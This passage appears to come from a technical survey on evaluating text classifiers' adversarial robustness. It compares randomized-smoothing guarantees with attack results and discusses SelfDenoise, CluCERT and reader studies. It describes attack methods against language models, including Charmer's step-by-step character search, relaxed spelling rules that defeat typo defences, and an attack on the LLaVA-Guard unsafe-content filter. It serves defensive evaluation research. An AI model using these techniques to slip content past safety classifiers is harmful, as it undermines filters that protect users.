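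The upper bound set by empirical robust accuracy can also drop over time. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that empirical robust accuracy reflects only the attacks available when it was measured. A valid guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented.

Measuring both figures on the same texts also lets researchers check the guarantees. If an attack fools the classifier on a guaranteed text, using only changes the guarantee covers, then the proof or the code is wrong, or the random sampling was unlucky. The two totals alone would rarely reveal this, so researchers need to compare the results text by text.

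### When the order fails

Measured accuracy can be lower than guaranteed accuracy. With 90% of the words masked, Zeng and colleagues reported guarantees against five changed words for at least half of the AG News items, but RanMASK's robust accuracy under DeepWordBug at the same masking rate was 39.6%. These results are compatible because the guarantees were for votes with RoBERTa as the base classifier, while DeepWordBug was run against averaged scores from BERT and could probably misspell far more than five words.

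The guarantee and the attack may allow different changes, as long as the guarantee covers every change the attack can make. Guaranteed accuracy then cannot exceed measured accuracy. For example, a guarantee against replacing any two words also covers misspelling two words. The gap between the two figures may be wide, because misspellings are a small part of what the guarantee covers, but both remain valid bounds. If the attack can go beyond the guarantee, by changing a third word or splitting one in two, the figures no longer bound the same value.

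Comparing the best published figures doesn't work either. For one standard set of small photographs and one limit on pixel changes, Li and colleagues list a best certified accuracy of 40%, while the best accuracy under strong attacks was above 65%. These figures come from different classifiers, each trained to do well on one of the two measures, so either classifier's true robust accuracy could lie outside that range.

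Sampling error also affects guaranteed accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls the usual figure "approximate" because each guarantee has a small chance of being false, and shows how to correct for this. If 40% of texts are truly robust and the procedure wrongly certifies at most 5% of the others, the reported figure could average up to 43%. The real error should be smaller, since a false guarantee is likely only for texts close to the threshold.

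Using fewer random copies weakens the guarantee without changing the classifier's full vote. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) calls this loss the certified accuracy drop. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 87% of the masked copies of a 40-word text, with four words visible in each copy. Under the stricter condition, a guarantee against four changed words requires a lower bound of at least 0.856 on that share. With 5,000 copies the bound is about 0.862, which is enough. With 500 it is about 0.84, so the guarantee covers only three changed words.

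Measuring accuracy on a sample of texts adds sampling error. With 100 texts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If researchers certify one sample and attack another, the guaranteed accuracy (the lower bound) can exceed the measured accuracy (the upper bound) by chance.

### Why researchers still run the attacks

An attack can test classifiers that have no certificate, including most undefended models. Li and colleagues found that exact methods couldn't finish within a day per input on large, ordinarily trained networks, and that faster methods usually gave trivial guarantees. Smoothing needs only the predicted labels, so it can be applied to any classifier, but any guarantees it gives apply to the smoothed classifier's vote, not to the original model. To find out whether a defence improves on the undefended model, researchers therefore need a test that works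 on both.

Measured accuracy also provides a common test for defences with different guarantees. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) leave SAFER out of the certified comparison in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* because its guarantee covers only listed synonyms, but they include it when they run DeepWordBug and TextBugger.

Huang and colleagues offer another solution in their paper on AdaptDel, the defence that deletes more words from longer texts. They count the texts that each guarantee covers and compare the logarithms of these counts. This puts RanMASK, whose guarantee covers only replacements, on the same scale as methods that also cover insertions and deletions. AdaptDel and its tuned version increased the median count by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 230 words, each extra replacement adds about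 six orders of magnitude, so an increase of 30 orders would correspond to about five more replacements.

Nearly all the texts in such a count contain random words that no attacker would choose, so a larger count doesn't show how well a defence works against plausible attacks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. They make the guarantees their main result and put tests with common text attacks in an appendix.

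### SelfDenoise fills in the blanks

The case for SelfDenoise uses both guaranteed and measured accuracy. Zhang and colleagues introduced this defence in 2023, and Ji and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, presented it again in 2024. It addresses a weakness of RanMASK, whose base classifier must be trained on masked text. Retraining a large language model this way is expensive, and often impossible for people who can only submit prompts.

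SelfDenoise masks words and takes a vote as RanMASK does, but its language model replaces each mask with a suitable word before classifying the text. The prompt for this step includes worked examples, one of which completes "___ reassembled from ___ cutting-room ___ of any ___ daytime ___" as "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap". At masking rates of 70% or more, SelfDenoise deletes the masks instead, because filling them in from so few words may change the text's meaning.

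The proof behind RanMASK's guarantee still holds with this repair step. That proof requires two copies with the same visible words to get the same label. The model fills in the blanks from the visible words alone, so the repair can count as part of the base classifier.

Both papers tested the defence with Alpaca, and their results under attack are identical:

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, DeepWordBug | Robust accuracy, TextBugger |
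|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Alpaca, undefended | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | Alpaca, undefended | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

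SelfDenoise has the highest robust accuracy in all four comparisons. Both papers describe its advantage over the second-best method under DeepWordBug as 13.2% on SST-2 and 19.7% on AG News. These are relative gains. The absolute differences are 7.5 percentage points on SST-2 (64.5% versus 57.0%) and 11.5 points on AG News (70.0% versus 58.5%).

Undefended Alpaca had the second-highest accuracy on AG News under DeepWordBug. RanMASK and SAFER scored slightly lower under attack and had lower clean accuracy, so neither was worth using in that test.

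Some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Each result comes from 200 texts, so the gap between SelfDenoise's 55.5% and SAFER's 54.0% on SST-2 under TextBugger is three texts. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Ji and colleagues ran every experiment only once. Assuming the errors are independent, SelfDenoise leads by about 1.5 standard errors on SST-2 and 2.4 on AG News under DeepWordBug, and by about 2.7 on AG News under TextBugger. The evidence for an improvement is therefore stronger on AG News.

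SelfDenoise's gain under attack may also have little to do with masking. In these tests, every masking-based defence hid only 5% of the words, or about one word of an average SST-2 sentence, so most misspellings stayed visible. RanMASK did almost no better than undefended Alpaca under DeepWordBug. SelfDenoise also prompted Alpaca to fill in the blanks and return a natural and coherent sentence, and Alpaca may have corrected misspellings in the process. Having Alpaca rewrite the unmasked text before classifying it would test this explanation, but neither paper does so.

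### What SelfDenoise's guarantees cover

Both papers plot certified accuracy for changes to 1% to 10% of the words, using 100 texts per dataset and 500 masked copies per text. SelfDenoise had higher certified accuracy than RanMASK throughout. The papers state the gain as a number only for changes to 5% of the words, where it is 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These gains must also be relative, because with 100 texts a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. For instance, a rise from 52% to 58% is a relative gain of 11.5%, and a rise from 38% to 48% is a relative gain of 26.3%.

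For each limit, the researchers used validation texts to choose the masking rate that gave the best certified accuracy. The table sets Ji and colleagues' choices beside the number of whole words that each limit allows in a text of average length:

| Share of words changed | Whole words, SST-2 | Masked by RanMASK | Masked by SelfDenoise | Whole words, AG News | Masked by RanMASK | Masked by SelfDenoise |
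|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 0 | 10% | 30% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4% | 0 | 10% | 30% | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 5% | 1 | 80% | 70% | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 6% | 1 | 80% | 80% | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 7% | 1 | 80% | 80% | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 8% | 1 | 80% | 90% | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 9% | 1 | 80% | 90% | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 2 | 80% | 90% | 4 | 90% | 90% |

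The masking rates jump where the limit reaches one whole word. Four percent of a 20-word sentence is 0.8 words, so a guarantee for that limit doesn't have to cover any change. At masking rates of 50% or less, no guarantee against even one changed word is possible. The certified accuracies for 1% to 4% on SST-2, and for 1% and 2% on AG News, therefore only measure accuracy on lightly masked text.

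Short sentences have the same problem at higher limits. Even at a 10% limit, a sentence of nine words or fewer can count as certified without any protection against changes.

The papers also certified different classifiers from the ones they attacked. They had to mask 70% to 90% of the words to get guarantees against actual changes, but masked only 5% under attack, because lower rates had given better robust accuracy on the validation texts. The attacked classifier therefore has no such guarantee. The true robust accuracy of SelfDenoise at either masking rate could lie outside the range between the two published figures.

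Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's published procedure for both the radius and the estimate of β, so their work may also have RanMASK's off-by-one error in the radius and its optimistic estimate of β.

### Two descriptions of one attack

The 2023 and 2024 papers give different attack budgets. Zhang and colleagues state that the attacks could change at most 10% of the words in each text. Ji and colleagues report TextAttack's default settings, which don't limit the share of words changed. In an average SST-2 sentence, the first budget allows changes to two words and the second allows changes to nearly all of them. Yet both papers report the same eight pairs of robust accuracies, so at least one description of the budget must be wrong or incomplete.

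The official code, released under the title *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, has separate scripts for certified and empirical robust accuracy. Its instructions don't specify the attack's limits, so they don't resolve the conflict.

The results fit the 10% limit somewhat better. DeepWordBug succeeded on 42% of the SST-2 sentences that undefended Alpaca had labelled correctly, compared with 81% for BERT in the earlier test with default settings. TextBugger was also more effective against Alpaca than DeepWordBug was. A limit on changed words could explain this, since DeepWordBug would then gain little from its default budget of thirty edits. But this is weak evidence, because Alpaca is a much larger model than BERT and the attacks may have received different kinds of confidence scores from it.

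### Certifying one model and attacking another

*CluCERT*, by Wang and colleagues, reports both figures but in a way that separates them further. It first uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then makes altered copies by replacing random words with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote among the rest. Looking up synonyms avoids SelfDenoise's repeated requests to fill in blanks, and Wang and colleagues report that generating 1,000 copies was about 6.8 times as fast.

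They used 2,000 texts from each dataset. The certified radius is an average number of changed words, and the other columns give attack success rates:

| Dataset | Method | Mean certified radius | Success rate, TextBugger | Success rate, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 1.24 | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 44.6% | 35.7% |
| SST-2 | CluCERT | 1.58 | 41.3% | 31.2% |
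| AG News | RanMASK | 2.78 | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 3.08 | 34.4% | 30.9% |
| AG News | CluCERT | 3.51 | 29.8% | 26.9% |

CluCERT did best on every measure, but its radii are for ChatGPT-3.5 and its success rates are for Vicuna-7B, so together they can't bound the robust accuracy of either model. Cost may explain why the models differ, since an attack makes hundreds of queries per text, and each query would require paid ChatGPT requests for many copies of the text.

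The guarantee also looks doubtful because the radius counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker changes the original. Altering a single word in the original could lead the language model to keep different words, which might change several positions in the shortened text.

The synonyms cause another problem, because the proof assumes that a copy stays the same if the attacker's word is hidden. This holds in SelfDenoise, where the model receives only the other words. CluCERT's implementation uses WordNet, a database of related words, which seems to require looking up the hidden word. If an attacker changes "awful" to "lovely", a copy that would have contained "dreadful" might contain "charming" instead. The attacker could then influence even the copies that the proof treats as safe. Wang and colleagues also estimate the attacker's possible effect on the remaining copies as RanMASK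 does, by assuming that the choice of changed words is roughly independent of the model's predictions.

CluCERT's success rates may also have an unusual denominator. Its eight figures for RanMASK and SelfDenoise are all within one point of 100% minus the robust accuracy reported in the earlier SelfDenoise papers. For SelfDenoise on SST-2 under TextBugger, for example, 100% − 55.5% is 44.5%, and CluCERT's table lists 44.6%. This suggests that CluCERT's success rate is the share of all texts that end up with the wrong label, including those the classifier mislabelled from the start. CluCERT's robust accuracy under TextBugger would then be 58.7% on SST-2 and 70.2% on AG News, compared with about 53% and 59% under the usual definition of success rate.

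Such a close match is surprising because the earlier results came from a different model, Alpaca, and from only 200 texts. Differences of several points would be normal. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the similarity.

### An attack aimed at the guaranteed limit

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, come closer to a matched pair of guaranteed and measured accuracy. They defended LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks text and images together for unsafe content. Their system adds noise to the image, randomly replaces tokens at the end of the text, and labels the combination unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the altered copies get that label. For each combination, the system calculates how many added tokens and how large an image change it can withstand.

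The attack targeted this same system and started from the same limits. It repeatedly adjusted the added text and the image to increase the share of copies labelled safe, which is the quantity that the guarantee bounds. To succeed, it had to push that share above about 99.995%. The results for 20 combinations were:

| Attack budget | Copies labelled safe |
|---|---|
| The certified limits | 74.3% |
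| Three times the certified image change | 76.6% |
| Two more tokens than certified | 76.4% |
| Four more tokens than certified | 90.2% |

One sentence in the paper defines these percentages as the share of trials that crossed the decision threshold, which would mean that most of the attacks worked. But Delattre and colleagues conclude that the attack didn't violate the guarantee, which makes sense only if the percentages are average shares of copies, as they are in the table.

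The attack's failure at the certified limits is expected if the guarantee is valid. Its failure beyond them could mean that the system is more robust than the proof can show, or that the attack was too weak. The low threshold also makes success very hard, since the attacker has to make almost every copy look safe. It may cause false alarms in ordinary use, because a harmless combination is labeled unsafe if just one copy in about 20,000 is.

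## When the measured figure is too high or too low

A measured accuracy can contain errors in both directions at once. The attack can miss a change that would have worked, so a vulnerable text counts as robust and raises the figure. It can also alter a text so much that the original label no longer fits, and counting that text as a failure lowers the figure.

### What a greedy search misses

DeepWordBug and TextBugger are greedy searches, meaning that they never go back to undo a change, so they leave most combinations of changes untried.

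Morris and colleagues measured how much a more thorough search adds. They attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews with two search methods. One was TextFooler's greedy search. The other was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts, combines the most promising ones and alters them again. They ran both under TextFooler's own limits on word replacement and again under much stricter ones:

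| Limits | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Under TextFooler's limits, the classifier still labelled 8.9% of the texts correctly after the greedy search and 5.0% after the genetic search. The relative difference is large, but the gap is only about four percentage points, and the genetic search took 42 times as many queries. Greedy search therefore seems to be a fairly small source of error for word replacement, though this conclusion does not extend to misspellings.

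### Fewer edits, more successes

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, introduced an attack called Charmer that searches for misspellings much more widely than DeepWordBug does. It treats every character, and every gap before, between or after characters, as a position it can edit. A text of l characters therefore has 2l + 1 positions. Charmer then repeats these steps:

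1. Put a space at each position in turn and record how the classifier's confidences change.
2. Keep the 20 positions where the space did the most damage.
3. At each of these, try every character that occurs in the dataset, and also try deleting what is there.
4. Keep the single most damaging edit, and stop if the label has changed.

The measure of damage is the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label minus its confidence in the correct one. The prediction changes from correct to wrong when this difference rises above zero.

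Charmer is greedy too, since it commits to one edit at a time. But it ranks the positions again after every edit, whereas DeepWordBug ranks the words once, and it can edit the same word repeatedly. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the top position. The edits in this table are average edit distances in characters:

| Attack | BERT, AG News: success | Edits | BERT, SST-2: success | Edits | Llama 2, SST-2: success | Edits |
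|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 100% | 1.7 | 95.5% | 2.6 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 | Not run | – |

Charmer could make at most 20 edits to a news item, so every text it produced is within DeepWordBug's limit of 30. BERT can therefore be robust to 30 character edits on at most 1.5% of the news items it labels correctly, but the figure measured with DeepWordBug is 39.5%. DeepWordBug could not have produced some of Charmer's texts, because the library version leaves very common words alone and edits each word only once, but a real attacker has no reason to follow those rules.

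The choice of attack also affects how models compare. When DeepWordBug is the only attack, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, looks 31 points more robust than BERT on SST-2. Under Charmer-Fast the gap is less than 5 points, so most of Llama 2's apparent advantage was specific to DeepWordBug.

Charmer is slower than DeepWordBug, taking 8.7 seconds per news item on BERT compared with 0.8. It also makes far more queries. For a 240-character item, it ranks 481 positions and then, with an alphabet of, say, 90 characters, tries 1,820 candidates. That is about 2,300 queries for each edit, ten times what DeepWordBug needs for a whole item. Under a cap of 100 queries per text, Charmer could not finish its first ranking.

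### Rules that flatter a spelling defence

Limiting the kinds of misspelling can hide a weakness completely. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two defences on SST-2. The first is a trained spelling corrector in front of BERT. The second gives similar words a shared code, so that a word and its likely typos reach the classifier as the same input. Earlier tests of both had used attacks that obeyed five rules, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer with one rule dropped at a time:

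| Rule dropped | Success against the corrector | Success against shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Never change a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words of under four letters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Leave the last letter alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave the first letter alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

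With all five rules in force, the classifier with shared codes had a robust accuracy of 83%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 84%. Without the rule about lower-case letters, the attack could also add spaces, and robust accuracy fell below 2%.

The rules are meant to keep each word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker can make one word unreadable if the sentence still makes sense. TextBugger only partly tests such defences, because its inserted spaces and look-alike characters break the lower-case rule but its deletions and swaps follow most of the others.

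### The ranking of defences depends on the attack

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues ran three attacks against each defence, with the same limits for all. One defence, FreeLB, is a form of adversarial training that alters word vectors instead of texts. During training, it shifts each text's vectors in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. FreeLB caps the total shift. Li and colleagues' variant, FreeLB++, removes the cap and takes more steps, so t steps of length α can move the vectors by up to tα.

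This table gives robust accuracy for some of the defences, all with BERT as the underlying model:

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on altered texts | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
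| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ scores 13.6 points higher than RanMASK under TextFooler and 10.9 higher under TextBugger, but 7.7 lower under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT's own predictions. Each figure comes from 1,000 texts, so the standard error of such a difference is a little over 2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. An evaluation that used only one of these attacks could therefore favor either defense, depending on the attack. On IMDB, FreeLB++ ranks first under all three attacks, although its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is only 1.4 points.

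The improvement from FreeLB to FreeLB++ also depends on the attack. On AG News, FreeLB++ is about 20 points better under TextFooler and 23 under TextBugger, but 2 points worse under BERT-Attack. When Li and colleagues raised the cap from 0.01 to 1, FreeLB's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 45.8% under TextFooler but fell from 43.6% to 42.5% under BERT-Attack. Training on shifted vectors may prepare a network for TextFooler and TextBugger because they choose replacements whose vectors lie close to the original word's, whereas the replacements BERT suggests in BERT-Attack can lie much further away.

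Measured robust accuracy can also be too high because the defence was built with the attacker's synonym list. SAFER's robust accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 46.6% when its synonym lists came from the same source as the attack's and 31.8% when they came from a different one. Two other synonym-based defences gained 11 and 16 points from sharing the attack's source. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers build defences without the attacker's list, since defenders cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses.

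Training against one kind of change doesn't necessarily help with another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with single-character edits, the success rate of a one-edit version of Charmer fell from 64% to 20%, but TextFooler's stayed at 95%. Training with a word-replacement attack instead lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71%, while Charmer's rose from 64% to 67%. They describe this rise as a loss of robustness to misspellings, but the 67% figure varied by almost 5 points between training runs, so the rise may be noise.

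### DeepWordBug among five attacks

Huang and colleagues put AdaptDel and three other defences through five attacks, this time with RoBERTa as the underlying model. On IMDB, robust accuracy was:

| Defence | BAE-I | CLARE | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 73.0% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| RanMASK | 68.0% | 68.0% | 49.5% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| CERT-ED | 69.0% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
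| AdaptDel | 66.0% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 48.5% | 57.5% |

Under DeepWordBug alone, the four defences are hard to tell apart, with a gap of at most 5.5 points, or 11 of the 200 test reviews. FreeLB is the best of the four under BAE-I and CLARE but gives almost no protection under BERT-Attack. Its accuracy also varied between attacks on spam detection, though less. It kept 96% accuracy under CLARE, 79.5% under DeepWordBug and 51% under TextFooler, while the three smoothed classifiers stayed between 93% and 95% throughout. On unreliable news articles, every defence kept at least 87% under every attack.

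Some of the high figures may reflect searches that ended early. Each attack had 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and a text counted as robust if either ran out. BAE-I and CLARE can insert words as well as replace them, so they have more possible changes to search. Huang and colleagues list a timeout as one of four possible outcomes of an attack, but their results combine timeouts with ordinary failures.

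AdaptDel did no better than CERT-ED here, despite its larger guarantees. Huang and colleagues explain that they tuned its deletion rate for the worst case the proof covers, which doesn't necessarily help against these particular attacks.

Their results also contradict the 2021 benchmark. On IMDB under TextFooler, FreeLB beat RanMASK by 7 points in the benchmark but lost to it by 33 in the later tests. The underlying models differed, and the later tests apparently didn't limit the share of words an attack could change. The attacks on the smoothed classifiers also probably received vote shares, which hide an attack's progress, while FreeLB returned ordinary confidences. Any of these differences could have favoured smoothing.

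### Counting only the texts that survive everything

A partial remedy is to combine several attacks text by text, so that a text counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. This can reverse the order of two defences. Take two invented ones that each label ten texts correctly:

| | Texts DeepWordBug breaks | Texts TextBugger breaks | Separate accuracies | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
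| Defence A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% and 50% | 50% |
| Defence B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% and 60% | 30% |

Defence B scores better than Defence A under each attack separately, but an attacker who can try both attacks breaks seven of B's texts and only five of A's.

The separate totals published for each attack don't show whether FreeLB++ or RanMASK is better against all three attacks in the benchmark. If the attacks ran on the same 1,000 news items, FreeLB++'s combined accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41.8%, and RanMASK's anywhere from 0% to 37.9%. The real figures are probably towards the top of those ranges, because some texts are easy for every attack.

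Combining attacks can take little extra compute if the one that needs the least runs first. After DeepWordBug, a researcher would have to run Charmer only on the roughly 40% of news items that BERT still labels correctly. If the classifier is randomized, each extra attack also adds a chance that its vote comes out wrong by luck, so the altered texts need rechecking.

The combined figure is still an upper limit on true robust accuracy. DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all change words in order of importance, so a defence that disturbs the ranking could defeat all four. Adding attacks also means that more invalid altered texts are counted as successful attacks, which lowers the figure without showing a real weakness in the classifier.

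### Does the altered text keep its label?

In the TextBugger group's 2018 study, the 297 readers who marked suspicious words also labelled the texts. About three readers judged each of 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled their target classifiers. They labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. With roughly 1,500 judgements for each set, the 0.6-point gap is within chance, and nearly all the mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts.

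So TextBugger's successes on texts like these are real, but the study is much weaker evidence about 20-word sentences. An IMDB review has about 200 words, and TextBugger usually changed fewer than 20 of them, so a reader can tell whether the reviewer liked the film without understanding any of the altered words.

DeepWordBug has no comparable evidence. Gao and colleagues say its altered texts look similar to the originals, and illustrate this with sentences in which only a few letters change. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the reader studies behind 15 attacks and records no participants for DeepWordBug.

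On a short sentence, DeepWordBug's budget of thirty edits can make the text very hard to read. For example, one random substitution per word could turn the invented 20-word review "A slow start gives way to a warm and funny story about two brothers who have not spoken in years" into "Q slox stert gixes wao tb k wamm anh fuvny stohy abomt tqo brotherz wha hame nol spoqen iz yearq." A patient reader might recover most of that, but many would give up. This matters most for the original algorithm, which always uses its whole budget. The library version needed only 3.7 edits on average against BERT on SST-2.

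When people have checked a sample of the successful texts, a researcher can correct the result:

corrected accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate × share of successes that keep their label).

BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4%, so DeepWordBug's success rate of 81.4% implies a robust accuracy of 17.2%. If the original label no longer fit a tenth of the successful adversarial texts, the corrected figure would be 24.7%. This is an upper limit, because an attack required to preserve the label would have kept searching and might have found valid texts to replace them.

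DeepWordBug's 17.2% is probably too high, even if some of its own texts are invalid, because Charmer brought BERT's accuracy on SST-2 down to 0% with 1.5 edits on average. So few edits leave most sentences readable. A single letter can still reverse the meaning, as when "never" becomes "ever", and an attack that always picks the most damaging edit will tend to find such cases. But such cases are unlikely to account for many of Charmer's successes.

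### Stricter checks on meaning

Automatic limits on meaning can reverse the verdict on a classifier. Morris and colleagues adjusted TextFooler until people agreed, on average, that its changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected any change that introduced an error according to a grammar checker. Ratings of meaning run from 1 to 5, and SNLI and MNLI are sets of sentence pairs for which they collected no ratings:

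| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Nearly all of this came from the limits on changes in meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate on short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

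Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. For text classification, that may go too far, because a text can change its meaning and keep its label. The 2023 reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues bears this out. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, produced by nine word-replacement attacks:

| Texts | Labelled correctly by readers | Suspected of being computer-altered |
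|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, but gave them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. The strict version of TextFooler presumably rejects many texts that readers would still label correctly, so the robust accuracy measured with it is too high for sentiment classification.

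BAE and CLARE produced some of the less suspicious texts, but readers did little better than guessing at the labels. A classifier's changed answer on such a text may therefore be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of altered words and the accuracy of readers' labels. A ten percent limit makes a text look more natural but doesn't guarantee that it keeps its label.

These figures allow a rough check on FreeLB's drop from 94% to 6% accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack. Readers' accuracy on BERT-Attack's texts was a fifth lower than on the originals. If a fifth of the successes were invalid, FreeLB's corrected accuracy would be about 24%. If readers could only guess the labels of invalid texts, and guessed right half the time, 46% of the successes would be invalid and the corrected accuracy would also be about 46%. Both figures are below AdaptDel's uncorrected 57.5%,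 so invalid texts don't explain why FreeLB did worse, especially since IMDB's longer reviews probably lose their labels less often than the short texts in the study.

### Do attackers have to write well?

Many attackers don't need fluent text, so a check that rejects clumsy writing can make a classifier look safer than it is. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue, however, that fake news and phishing have to convince a human reader, and that awkward wording gives them away. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) raises the more practical objection that a grammar checker can easily detect altered texts containing errors.

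The second objection is weak for the kinds of text these classifiers often handle. In the TextBugger study, about a third of the errors in the sampled texts were there before the attack. Readers spotted 38% of those original errors and 30% of the ones TextBugger had added. A filter that rejected every comment containing a mistake would block many genuine comments.

It is less clear how much bad grammar worries readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected texts with grammar errors 44.6% of the time and texts without them 73.0% of the time. But their questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so the "yes" answers may have been for correct texts. If so, the two groups may be swapped, which would mean that bad grammar does arouse suspicion. A swap would also explain why people seemed to report fewer errors in more heavily altered texts while a grammar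 checker found more.

How fluent an attacker's text must be depends on the target. A phisher who poses as a bank can't send "yuor acconut", so DeepWordBug's successes overstate the danger from that attacker. Someone trying to get an insult past a comment filter can misspell freely, provided the reader still understands it. For a comment filter, it is therefore useful to show readers a sample of the altered comments and ask whether they are still abusive. If readers recognise 90 out of 100 as abusive, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a robust accuracy based on a few hundred texts.
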